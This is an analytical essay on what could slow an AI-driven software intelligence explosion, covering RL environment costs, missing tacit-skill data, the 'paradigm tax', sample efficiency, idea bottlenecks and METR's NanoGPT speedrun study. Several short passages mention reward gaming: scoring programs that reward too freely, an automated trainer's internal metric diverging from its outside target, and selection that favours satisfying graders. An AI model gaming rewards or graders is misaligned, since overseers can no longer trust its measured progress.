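AI companies still pay people for much of their best data. According to Transformer, the companies' spending on outside data has risen over the past two years to billions of dollars a year. Reinforcement learning environments are a growing part of that spending. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year.

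According to Barber and Denain's interviews, a single task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, though an especially complex programming task can cost $20,000. Many tasks take place inside a copy of a real product. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, while a good copy of a complex program such as Slack, the workplace messaging service, can cost $300,000. A company that wants exclusive use pays four or five times as much. $1 billion would buy half a million tasks at $2,000 each.

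Using a task can cost more than buying it. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at a task, that each attempt takes 500,000 tokens, and that a million tokens cost $15. Using a task in one training run then costs $480, and using it in five costs $2,400. Mechanize sells environments, so it benefits if customers decide that cheap tasks waste money. But if its estimate is about right, getting a $2,000 task for free would reduce the total cost of buying it and using it in five runs by only 45%, and for a $200 task the reduction would be 8%. Automating this work would therefore help mainly by supplying tasks faster, which matters more to the self-improvement loop than their price.

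At present, people limit that supply. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for several leading AI companies, told Transformer that the work depends heavily on human expertise. His company needs specialists in attacking AI systems to design tasks that teach models to resist hidden malicious instructions, and he said there are "only so many" top ones to hire. He warned that a company that tries to go too fast will "just produce slop". Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought experts were easier to find than to manage. They had trouble checking the quality of so much work, and one worried about contractors secretly having a language model do it.

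AI systems could take over some of this work soon. They can already write code for simulated websites and generate difficult mathematics problems with checked answers. AI research is well suited to this because a company can observe its own models at work and build tasks around their failures. Davidson also notes that human experts can keep contributing until fairly late in an intelligence explosion, which would make the transition less abrupt.

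The results so far are uneven. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that developers often have AI write buggy copies of websites, which are useless for training. Chen and colleagues report that scoring programs written by language models may give rewards too freely or contain mistakes about how the simulation works, so they need repeated debugging. A company that automates task design therefore also has to automate the search for flaws in the tasks, or its human experts will spend their time looking for them.

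The most complete demonstration that Chen and colleagues found is A-Evolve-Training, a system that managed the whole post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model without human involvement. Over several weeks, it proposed changes to the data and training methods, ran the training and decided which changes to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, just behind the best human entry at 0.87, and placed eighth out of about 4,000. Partway through, its internal measure of progress kept reaching new records while its results on an outside target did not improve. The system could detect this only because people had given it that target, and it changed its approach in response.

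## Skills that no dataset records

Much of what people do at work leaves no record that a model could learn from. A research paper describes an experiment that worked, but seldom explains how the researchers chose it, or why they dropped one alternative after two days and another after two months. A company can't easily fill this gap with synthetic data, because it first needs either examples of good decisions or a way to score decisions. In Davidson's scheme, this is a shortage of coverage. It could delay the automation of AI research, slow an intelligence explosion already in progress, or keep its effects inside the laboratory.

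### The unwritten parts of AI research

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that for most tasks the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone performing the task. He compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Code is the main exception, since the text of a program is the product. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, companies would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to make up for the missing programming data. He thinks most other skills lack such data now. Models that learn more from each example would not solve this problem, because they would still need examples to learn from.

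Reed told Transformer that this also applies to AI research. Researchers have to design experiments, coordinate dozens of research agendas and run computing clusters the size of small cities. Some of the knowledge they need is in people's heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has done yet.

Reed also thinks collecting the data would be slow even at a willing firm. Suppose every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, wore a camera, narrated their work and answered the AI's questions. He suspects the project would need months of recordings to begin, the first attempt would fail, and engineers would then have to learn how to use this new kind of data. He expects such delays to add up to several years.

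TSMC's skills would be hard to record, but a software intelligence explosion doesn't require AI to learn chipmaking, because the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. An AI company would find it easier to record its own researchers, since much of their work already takes place on computers and leaves behind code changes, messages and experiment logs.

### What AI companies can learn from their own work

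In an essay for Forethought, Davidson mainly replies that when an AI system is weak at some research task, the company can watch it fail on real work, then have models and human experts produce demonstrations, tests or an environment for that skill. Reed partly concedes the point, noting that Anthropic benefits from using its own coding tools.

Access to researchers' work doesn't guarantee enough examples to learn from. A company with 2,000 researchers who each finish four projects a year would have 8,000 complete projects a year to learn from, far fewer than the half a million shorter training tasks that $1 billion would buy. Examples of the largest decisions, such as which architecture to use for the next flagship model, are far rarer. AI systems could practise these decisions on small models, but some ideas work differently on large ones.

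Davidson notes that reinforcement learning on one skill still seems to improve other skills only a little, so companies may have to build data for most parts of a complicated job. According to Reed, Mechanize describes each of its environments as a week's work for one engineer, aimed at one observed failure. If automation required fixing 1,000 such failures, 50 engineers could do it in 20 weeks. It would take far longer if each failure became visible only after the company had fixed the previous one and trained a new model.

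AI can also match human researchers overall without learning everything they do. Davidson expects people to keep the parts of the work with little data, where their advantage over AI is greatest. He guesses that people and AI together might then supply ten times as much research labour as people alone. If labour accounts for about half of progress, software would improve roughly three times as fast. Missing data is therefore less of an obstacle to starting an acceleration, but the work left to people could still limit how far it goes.

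### The paradigm tax

Even if a company trains AI to match its researchers, the AI may stop matching them when it must work with new techniques that no human-written material explains. Davidson calls this loss of skill the paradigm tax.

He expects AI to reach human level at research with uneven abilities. It will be faster and more knowledgeable than people, and there will be many more copies of it, but it will need far more data to learn a new skill. It will make up for this weakness by training on an enormous amount of human material. Current models handle the Transformer so well because they have trained on millions of tutorials, blog posts, answered questions and programs that use it. They learn current ways of working from environments built from human software.

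Davidson expects AI systems doing research during an intelligence explosion to invent techniques as important as mixture of experts, and probably some as important as the Transformer, along with new programming languages and new ways of organising research. Nobody will have written tutorials for these, so AI could be as good as people at using existing techniques but worse than them at using the ones it invented. Inventing something is also easier than understanding it deeply. Davidson points out that physicists understand general relativity far better now than Einstein did in 1917.

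The company could add the AI's own report on each invention to the next training set, but Davidson thinks a few papers wouldn't help much. Models didn't master the Transformer from the original paper alone. The company therefore has to either spend time and compute teaching its models each new technique or keep using familiar techniques and miss out on better ones, and both options slow progress.

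Davidson doesn't think this would stop progress from accelerating, because every new paradigm starts without a human literature, which lengthens each step by about the same proportion. In his example, AI without this bottleneck would take four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If a bottleneck makes both steps 50% longer, they take six months and six weeks, so the second is still much shorter. He also describes the delay as temporary, since it disappears once AI can learn new techniques from very little material.

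The argument depends on the tax not growing much. In Davidson's example, the tax makes the second step take one and a half times as long as it otherwise would, and the acceleration would disappear only if it took six times as long. With a weaker feedback loop, a much smaller increase would be enough. In the earlier example with an r of 1.2, where each doubling of efficiency took about 93% as long as the one before, the acceleration would end if the tax lengthened each doubling by about 7% more than the last. The tax could grow like this if inventions build on earlier inventions that are also missing from human writing.

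A reader of Davidson's essay raised a more basic objection, that an intelligence explosion may be difficult or impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people do. Researchers have to keep updating their judgement as the field changes, and AI that needed huge amounts of data to do this would fall behind. If so, AI would have to become sample-efficient before an explosion rather than through one.

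Human researchers also have to learn new techniques, and no one has long experience with a technique that has just been invented. Davidson credits Carl Shulman with the observation that AI should eventually have the advantage in learning new techniques, because it can read everything written about a technique and practise it in thousands of parallel copies.

### Ways to pay the tax

Making the missing tutorials accurate and varied is harder than generating them, which looks cheap. A million pages of 1,000 tokens each come to a billion tokens, which would cost $15,000 at the price Mechanize assumes for running a model. But before a model can explain a technique, it has to learn how the technique works by running experiments on chips that other research also needs. In experiments by Kang and colleagues, synthetic text worked best when mixed with ordinary web pages, and no such pages exist for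 a brand-new technique.

The essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a more promising method, which Yang and colleagues tested in 2025. They found pairs of related documents in a training set, taught a model to write one document from the other, and used it to produce new documents on the same ideas. Models trained on the enlarged set achieved up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much distinct text would have brought. The method learns from existing pairs, so it may work less well for a subject with only one or two documents.

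AI research has an advantage over many other subjects, because a new technique is usually a program that a model can run. The model can try the technique, change it and measure whether training improves, and so learn from practice as well as from text.

Another remedy is to make models better at learning unfamiliar things. Lee and colleagues (2026), described in the same essay, first trained a model on 160 million tokens of shifting grid patterns, each produced by a different hidden rule. The model then learned from ordinary text, mathematics or code about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a model that started from scratch. The patterns were also better preparation than ten times as many tokens of web text. The model seems to have learned from them how to work out a rule from examples and apply it, roughly as a researcher does with an unfamiliar technique.

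A model can also learn from material it is given, without retraining, which is called in-context learning. For example, a leading model can often use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation once. Davidson considers in-context learning much more sample-efficient than training, but less flexible than human learning and unable to continue for as long.

*EdgeBench* (2026) tested how well five leading models learn from feedback over 12 hours of submitting solutions and receiving scores. Weaker models relied too much on their own rough measures of success, made several unrelated changes at once, or kept exploring a direction after feedback had ruled it out. These faults concern how to do research rather than what the model knows, so tutorials on a new technique might not fix them. Twelve hours is also much shorter than the months a researcher may spend mastering a new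 method.

### Learning algorithms and trained networks

After a software intelligence explosion, AI would still have little data on most jobs outside AI research. With current methods, a company might need millions of demonstrations of each job. Davidson expects the explosion to solve this problem, because superhuman AI researchers would develop a way for AI to learn from as little data as a person needs, or less.

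He thinks some combination of four approaches will work. Training from scratch could become more efficient, though he is unsure whether it would reach human level. In-context learning could improve if models stored what they learned as internal numerical states instead of words. Models could turn a little real data into a lot of synthetic data, and automated researchers could search for new methods.

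Davidson argues that a learning algorithm developed on digital tasks could also work in a hospital or a factory. Many people doubt this because trained networks often fail outside the conditions they trained in, but Davidson replies that this confuses a trained network with the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm can master either game if it trains on that game. The Transformer was designed to process text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savannah, yet people can learn abstract mathematics.

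Unlike evolution, AI companies could also aim for transfer. They could develop a learning method on mathematics and code, then test it on World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software and a few physical tasks, and keep revising it until it worked on all of them.

These examples show that learning algorithms can transfer, but the artificial ones don't show transfer from little data. In a comment on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, Steven Byrnes points out that AlphaZero trained on 40 million games against itself. Those games had exact rules and were very easy to restart. Robots that use Transformers still need a lot of robot data. Only people combine broad transfer with little data, and evolution selected human brains in the real world, not in a simulation.

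People also bring a lot of knowledge to each new task. The same essay cites a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues changed the graphics of a simple video game so that ladders, enemies and other objects no longer looked familiar. People took over 20 minutes to finish the altered game, compared with under 2 minutes for the original. Part of human sample efficiency therefore comes from years of earlier experience. An AI entering a workplace would need some equivalent, which video and simulations might provide.

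Reed asks how automated researchers could tell which of two learning algorithms is better without real problems to test them on. Davidson's plan is a reasonably good answer for tasks with quick results, but a weaker one where the available tests are poor substitutes for the work, which can happen even in programming. Reed cites a finding that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on SWE-bench, a coding test. Choosing a learning algorithm by such scores could select the one that is best at satisfying graders.

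### How efficiently current systems learn

Current models need far more training data than people do. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion tokens, about 180,000 times as many.

Larger models need less data, but this can explain only a little of the gap. Patel uses the formula from the Chinchilla study to calculate that even an infinitely large model would need about a tenth as much data to reach the same loss. Counting what people see and hear narrows the gap more. Patel estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens of sensory input during childhood, which would reduce the gap with Qwen3 to between a hundredfold and a few thousandfold. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* suggests that the total could match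 or exceed the training data of leading models. Patel and Byrnes object that people born blind or deaf receive far less of this input and are just as intelligent.

Some programs learn particular tasks much faster by building an internal model of their surroundings and practising inside it. The same essay describes EfficientZero V2, which beat the human baseline on average across a set of Atari games after about two hours of play in each. It did badly at games that require long exploration before any reward. This way of learning also uses much more computation for each hour of experience.

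Once trained, leading systems can also learn small unfamiliar tasks quickly. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a system in a new turn-based game without instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions the system takes with the number people need. People can solve every game, but no leading AI system scored as high as 1% when the test came out in March 2026.

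By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its earlier reasoning. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the fair comparison for the 62.7% is the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored under the same conditions.

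Memory accounts for part of this improvement. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when it could retain its reasoning and condense long histories. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. So the earlier models seemed unable to learn partly because they could not remember what they had worked out.

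These results support Davidson's hopes for in-context learning more than his hopes for training from scratch. Astra needed an enormous amount of training before it could learn a new game in a few moves. The games are also far more limited than a job, with fixed rules and quick feedback, so they don't show whether a system could spend months learning how a particular hospital works.

### Recording people at work

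Davidson estimates that if the whole world cooperated, gathering the data for most jobs would take only months. For each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear head-mounted cameras, which would give AI 300 years of experience in four months. The arithmetic is right, since 4,000 person-months is 333 years, or about 690,000 recorded hours at 40 hours a week.

Whether a total of 300 years of recordings from 1,000 people would be enough depends on the learning algorithm. If those people were drivers averaging 30 miles an hour, they would cover about 21 million miles. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles on public roads without a driver, and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion with its supervised self-driving software. The recordings would probably be too little for methods like those, but far more than enough for a method as efficient as human learning.

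Recording many people at once also isn't the same as recording long careers, because a four-month recording can't show how a decision turned out a year later. This matters a great deal for managing a company, though it may hardly matter for processing invoices. Davidson expects AI to learn jobs specific to one role more slowly, by shadowing the person who does them.

Transformer reports that the recordings would probably also be too unstructured for current methods to use. A result from Dreamer 4 is more encouraging. This system learned to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft entirely from 2,500 hours of recorded play. When only 100 of those hours included the player's mouse and keyboard actions, it still learned most of what it needed to predict the effects of actions. A company might likewise combine a lot of plain video with a small amount of detailed recording, though an office is much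 less predictable than Minecraft.

Patel thinks current models need "mind-stretching amounts" of expert demonstrations in every field. He estimates that teaching a model each skill takes at least hundreds of experts to write examples and scoring guides. He cites job advertisements for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files. Training models this way can still be profitable, because a company can spread the cost over billions of uses. But it suits common tasks much better than rare ones, and it means automating the economy one skill at a time.

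Davidson agrees that current algorithms need this much data. It is unclear whether AI systems that learn so inefficiently could invent a better way of learning.

### Where learning has to be slow

Self-driving cars are the usual example of AI that succeeded in simulation long before it succeeded in the real world. In a case study cited by Transformer, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare them with AlphaZero. Both learned through repeated practice, but AlphaZero took hours and self-driving cars have taken decades, because safety and practical considerations limit how quickly each version can learn from real driving.

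*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* offers another explanation, that the computers in cars are too small. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion parameters in compressed form, while a server for a leading language model may have about 70 times as much. Since smaller models need more data, AI running in a data centre might learn office work more easily than cars have learned to drive.

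Byrnes disagrees, arguing that no known algorithm, even on an arbitrarily large computer, could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, reading and watching videos, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. He thinks somebody would have used such an algorithm if one existed. The essay's author thinks there is about a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from around two years of varied driving. That would be a big improvement on current systems, but a teenager would still need far less practice.

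The precedent is probably most relevant to jobs where mistakes are dangerous and hard to undo. AI can practise on real contracts from the start because a lawyer can check each draft before anyone signs it, but it can't practise surgery that way.

Reed also argues that some data doesn't exist until somebody acts. Nobody knows how customers will respond to a new product until it is on sale, and even a perfect simulator couldn't predict it. This is a good argument against learning everything inside a data centre. But people have the same problem and learn on the job, and AI that learned as efficiently as people could do the same. How long that would take depends on the job. A shop can test a new price in a week, while a drug to slow ageing might take 60 years to test.

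### Companies that refuse to share

Businesses may also decide not to share their data. A company's records of how it works may be its main advantage over competitors, and those competitors could end up using an AI trained on the records. Davidson notes that companies selling AI to businesses now win customers by promising never to train on their data.

He expects high prices to overcome much of this reluctance, since the combined data could be worth more to an AI company than the owner could earn from it. The AI company could pay in its own shares. It could also train a separate model that works only for the business that supplied the data. This would protect the business's advantage, but AI would learn more slowly than it would by combining data from many firms.

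Bargaining can fail even when everyone would gain from a deal. Davidson imagines a sandwich industry in which a bread company, a butter company and a cheese company each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry earns $9, or $3 each. If only two sell, it earns $5, and the third company can demand $4 of that because everyone needs its data. Each company therefore does better by holding out while the others sell, so perhaps none will sell. Davidson isn't sure how realistic this is.

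Employees may also refuse to help train their replacements, and privacy law could delay the use of customer data. Davidson thinks competition would overcome most of this resistance, because firms that don't use AI would struggle against firms that do. He guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the software intelligence explosion. His estimate depends on a learning algorithm that doesn't yet exist and on the consent of many companies.

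Reed concludes that owners of useful data have more power than they realise. He also suggests that AI companies could avoid bargaining with them by entering industries themselves, for instance by building factories and hiring workers to wear cameras. The companies would get the data, but only as fast as they could build and run the businesses.

### When only narrow capabilities accelerate

Cunningham and colleagues model narrow and broad capabilities separately. In their model, only narrow capabilities feed back into research, so algorithms can improve faster and faster while AI gets little better at most jobs.

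The strength of the loop, S, is the percentage by which the speed of algorithmic improvement rises when efficiency rises by 1%. It includes both the effect of narrow capabilities and the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Algorithmic progress accelerates if S is above 1. For broad capabilities, the condition is:

S + σ > 1

Here σ (sigma) describes how the benefit to broad capabilities from better algorithms changes as algorithms improve. If a given percentage gain in efficiency always raises broad capabilities by the same percentage, σ is zero and both kinds of capability accelerate together. If AI runs short of data on ordinary jobs, each gain in efficiency helps less than the one before, and σ is negative.

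If S is 1.2, algorithms improve four times as fast after ten doublings of efficiency as they did at the start. The table shows how this affects broad capabilities for several hypothetical values of σ.

| σ | Benefit of a given efficiency gain after ten doublings | Growth of broad capabilities, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 4 times as fast |
| −0.1 | One half | 2 times as fast |
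| −0.2 | One quarter | Unchanged |
| −0.3 | One eighth | Half as fast |

In the last row, algorithmic research is accelerating while progress on ordinary work is slowing down.

Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that the corresponding quantity for AI capabilities overall is close to zero, because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen steadily with each doubling of training compute. But the index combines test scores, and Reed is concerned with skills that tests don't capture, so its steady rise is weak evidence that broad capabilities will keep pace.

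The researchers think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near future than a broad one. They expect it to extend beyond AI research to other work whose results are easy to check, including software and much of mathematics, while messier fields improve slowly. They acknowledge that this division is a strong simplification and that narrow progress could lead to broader progress. For example, a narrow system might discover a highly sample-efficient algorithm that keeps learning while in use, which is essentially what Davidson expects.

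Data could also come from the wider economy. In another version of the model, more capable AI raises economic output, which generates more data and pays for more chips, and both improve AI. Reed expects AI to learn most jobs in roughly this way. The speed of the loop would depend on how quickly businesses adopt AI and how much of their data they agree to share.

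## How a shortage of new ideas could hold the loop back

New ideas could run short in several ways. People might have to keep supplying them at human speed while AI speeds up the rest of the research. AI might generate its own ideas but run out of ones it can find. Or the current way of building AI might have a limit that only a different kind of learning can overcome. Critics often treat these as the same problem, but relying on people for ideas would limit the pace of research, while a missing kind of learning could halt it until somebody has the right idea.

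### When one stage stays at human speed

Suppose coming up with ideas takes 10% of the time in a research project, and everything else, such as writing code and running experiments, takes the other 90%. If AI does everything else k times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of:

1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 ÷ k)

If k is 10, the project is 5.3 times as fast, and if k is 100, it is 9.2 times as fast. The project can never be more than 10 times as fast, however large k is, because the ideas still take as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up.

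The limit is higher if people can move to the slow stage. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget among its tasks to make the fastest progress. When coding and experiments become almost free, the laboratory can spend ten times as much on ideas. In the version of the model that matches Amdahl's law, ideas then come ten times as fast. This multiplies the tenfold gain from the other stages, so the limit rises from 10 to 100.

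That assumes the programmers the laboratory no longer needs are just as good at having ideas, or that it can hire people who are. It also assumes that ten times as many people have useful ideas ten times as fast. If λ, the exponent for extra effort, is 0.6, they are only four times as fast, and the limit is about 40.

Jones also calculates limits for research in general, where about a third of spending goes to equipment, buildings and materials and the rest to people. He supposes that machines become infinitely productive at everything they already do and that AI takes over some of the researchers' tasks. The last column of the table comes from his formula, and the middle column applies Amdahl's law to the same case.

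| Share of researchers' tasks that AI takes over | Largest speed-up if staff and money stay put | Largest speed-up if they move to the slow tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5-fold | 2.25-fold |
| 25% | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 50% | 3-fold | 9-fold |
| 75% | 6-fold | 36-fold |
| 90% | 15-fold | 225-fold |

A tenfold acceleration is therefore impossible until AI can do about half of what researchers do, no matter how well it does the tasks it can already do. Jones points out that computers can already invert, in a minute, matrices that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly that fast.

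These limits depend heavily on how far progress on one task can make up for slow progress on another. A 2019 study that Jones co-wrote and cites estimated this for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found that the typical field was close to Amdahl's law. But the study compared people of differing ability, not people and machines. If tasks could make up for one another somewhat more easily, leaving 10% of spending untouched would cap progress at 1,000 times its old pace. If they couldn't make up for one another at all, the cap would be 10 times, even with staff free to move. Jones thinks the gains could be enormous in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as software design. AI research fits that description only partly, because it also needs large experiments.

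Even if research could speed up only tenfold, progress would still surge for a time. Suppose software efficiency is tripling each year, AI then makes research ten times as fast, and the need for human ideas prevents any further speed-up. If β is 0.5, so that each improvement is harder to find than the last, growth falls back to its old rate once efficiency has risen 100-fold. The company reaches that point in about 20 months, rather than a little over four years at the old rate. After that, progress is slower than before automation, unless the company adds people or AI starts supplying the ideas too.

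### When AI uses up the easy improvements

AI may instead run out of improvements it can make. The "growth spurts" that Cunningham and colleagues expect when AI can improve only one of two necessary processes follow a formula much like Amdahl's:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Here A is overall efficiency, A₁ is the efficiency of the process that AI can't improve, and A₂ is the efficiency of the one it can. If the two processes start out using equal resources, doubling A₂ makes the whole system 1.33 times as efficient. A tenfold gain in A₂ makes it 1.82 times as efficient, and a hundredfold gain 1.98 times.

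This limits progress more tightly than a slow stage does. A laboratory that works at ten times its old pace can keep improving its software for years, but one whose efficiency can at most double has only that doubling left to gain. The feedback also weakens long before efficiency has doubled. At the start, a 10% improvement in A₂ raises overall efficiency by nearly 5%. Once A₂ has grown a hundredfold, the same improvement adds only about 0.1%.

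Some processes also have a natural limit on how much they can improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the small programs that do the basic calculations on a chip. A kernel that already uses half the chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better programs, sped up an important kernel used to train the company's Gemini models by 23%. Google reported that this cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

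A model by Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, drops the assumption that AI works on a separate process. They compare AI to a robot that picks apples cheaply but reaches only the lower branches. If q is the share of possible improvements within AI's reach, and h and a are the amounts of human and AI effort, then:

share of improvements left = q × e^(−h − a) + (1 − q) × e^(−h)

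People can find improvements that AI can't, as well as those it can. Suppose an algorithm has 100 improvements left and AI can find 40 of them. For each $1,000 spent, people find 5% of all the remaining improvements, while AI finds half of the remaining ones within its reach.

| Spending | Found by people alone | Found by AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 5 | 20 |
| $3,000 | 14 | 35 |
| $10,000 | 40 | 40 |
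| $20,000 | 64 | 40 |
| $50,000 | 92 | 40 |

Running the AI a second time doesn't help, because it searches the same branches. The laboratory does best to spend the first $3,000 on AI and then switch to people, since the next $1,000 would yield 2.5 improvements if spent on AI and 3.25 if spent on people.

In most models of recursive self-improvement, better AI permanently raises the pace of research. In this model, each new generation of AI brings a one-time jump, after which human research continues at its old proportional rate. The jumps might be hard to see, because companies release AI models often and human discoveries give AI new things to improve. The model also gives a reason to doubt that r, the returns to research effort, can be used to predict what automated researchers will achieve. Estimates of r come from human research, which produced deep ideas as well as shallow ones. If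 an AI can find only the shallow ones, its returns fall towards zero as it uses them up.

METR (2026) looked for the point where the two curves cross, which it calls the expenditure horizon, in the NanoGPT speedrun. This is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. After interviewing two frequent contributors, METR estimated that each 1% speed-up costs about $2,500 in human labour. It then spent more than $10,000 running AI agents that started from a record of about 86 seconds, set in March 2026.

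GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up on retesting. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but the horizons across the models tested were only between zero and $3,000. People would get a speed-up of just over 1% for $3,000. METR's setup was probably inefficient, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, but METR doubts that a cheaper setup would have raised the final speed-up. Human contributors have not stalled in the same way, and the average gain from each of their contributions has stayed roughly constant since January 2025.

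The Decoder compares the horizons with an estimated $250,000 of human effort on the whole contest, and notes that METR left out newer models such as Claude Opus 5. METR also tested only AI working alone. People using AI might do much better than either people or AI alone.

The loop can continue without people if each generation of AI finds improvements that let the next generation find enough new ones. Suppose one generation finds 100 improvements, and these allow the next to find 120 new ones. If that ratio holds, each generation finds more than the last. If the second generation finds only 80, and the ratio stays at 0.8, the total never exceeds 500. The ratio depends on how many improvements are just beyond what the current generation can find. If there are few ideas of moderate difficulty, the loop could stop even if there are plenty of deeper ones. People could restart it by finding some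 of those deeper ideas themselves.

Cunningham and Shetty suspect that AI can make relatively few improvements to pretraining, because finding out whether a change works at full scale is expensive. They expect AI to do better at improving the instructions and software around a finished model, where each test is cheap.

### What critics say current methods lack

Some prominent researchers think that refining the current paradigm, pretraining followed by reinforcement learning, will never be enough to reach human-level intelligence.

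Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that predicting text can't teach a system how the physical world works. He wants AI to learn a "world model", largely from video, and use it to predict what its actions will do. Some of his more specific claims have not held up. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he said that no text model, even a future "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. By the following year, OpenAI's models could answer correctly when asked what happens to the object.

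LeCun has also argued that models that write one token at a time must fail at long tasks because their mistakes accumulate. If each token had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, a 10,000-token answer would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing no mistakes. But this calculation leaves out a model's ability to notice and fix its mistakes, and Genewein and colleagues cite a case in which AI moved a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. That case doesn't refute LeCun's main claim, since moving a program between languages requires no knowledge of physical objects.

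Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks current models lack the ability to generalise well. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, he compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and excels at it, while another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and later has a better career. Sutskever said the field was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research, but he didn't describe the method he hopes to find. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 count somewhat against his view, although the model's long training makes it similar to the student who practised for 10,000 hours.

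Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks the main problem is that language models learn what a person would say instead of what will happen. He told the same podcast in September 2025 that AI needs goals and has to keep learning from the results of its own actions. Companies have since moved somewhat towards his view by relying more on reinforcement learning, but their models still learn little once they are in use.

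Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AI agents able to work like human employees were about a decade away, partly because models can't keep learning. He added that coding agents had been little help when he built nanochat, his small open language model, because its code was too unusual. Five months later, he had an agent spend about two days trying to improve nanochat's training. According to Cunningham and Shetty, it tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20, which together improved training time by around 11%. Karpathy had missed all of them when tuning the model by hand. He said the work was not yet novel research.

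The critics' predictions about particular tasks have often failed quickly, but their claims about how models learn remain largely untested. These claims are hard to refute with test scores, because their defenders can always attribute a good score to the amount of training. A direct test would be to train a model on about as much data as a person receives and see whether it became as capable as a person.

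The critics may also be right about human-level intelligence but wrong about the loop, because an AI that can't learn a new job the way a person does might still be good enough at AI research to find a method that would let it.

### Whether AI could find the next paradigm

Transformer reports that optimists and sceptics about an intelligence explosion broadly agree that AI will need new paradigms, and mainly disagree about how long it will take to find them. The optimists expect automated researchers to find them quickly. Tom Davidson expects this because people learn from so little data, which he takes as proof that a more efficient method exists. Others expect the search to take five years, 20 years or longer. Tom Reed thinks finding new paradigms is the task that even very good automated researchers would be worst at.

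One reason for optimism is that AI has improved steadily even though large ideas have always been rare. Genewein and colleagues say that past gains in efficiency came largely from many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the Transformer. But Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain to two large ideas whose benefits grew with training compute. If they are right, a company with a fixed stock of chips could not count on the same steady progress.

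A company could also try to overcome a shortage of ideas by having a million AI researchers look for new paradigms at once. This would help, but the speed-up would be much smaller than the increase in the number of researchers. If λ is 0.6, a thousand times as many researchers work only 63 times as fast. Some ideas also depend on earlier ones. The Transformer relied on an attention mechanism from 2014 and residual connections from 2015, so a huge team in 2013 would have needed to invent both first.

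The compute for testing ideas is probably a tighter limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments in 2024 and 10% for final training runs. If testing whether a new paradigm works takes 1% of the compute used in a year's final runs, a company with the same split could test 900 candidates a year, provided it ran no other experiments. With a million AI researchers, each could test an idea about once every 1,100 years.

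Choosing the right ideas to test would then matter far more than having many. If one candidate in 10,000 works and the company chooses at random, 900 tests give it about a 9% chance of success within a year. If its researchers can pick candidates that are ten times as likely to work, the chance is 59%. Doubling the number of researchers changes neither figure unless it also improves their choices.

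Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, points out that whether better choices are possible depends on how good ideas are distributed. If they are scattered at random, intelligence can't help find them, and the number of tests determines the pace of discovery. If they follow a hidden pattern, AI that detected it could speed up the search a great deal. Good ideas in AI research follow at least some pattern, since researchers have often found useful methods by borrowing from neighbouring fields.

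Tests may also need much less compute than in this example. The Transformer's advantage was already clear in the tiny models that Gundlach and colleagues trained. Muon, an optimiser developed in the NanoGPT speedrun, was later used to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. Automated researchers could have found either idea with very little compute. They would have more trouble with an idea that helps only large models, or with a method for learning over many months, which may take a long time to test whatever the model's size.

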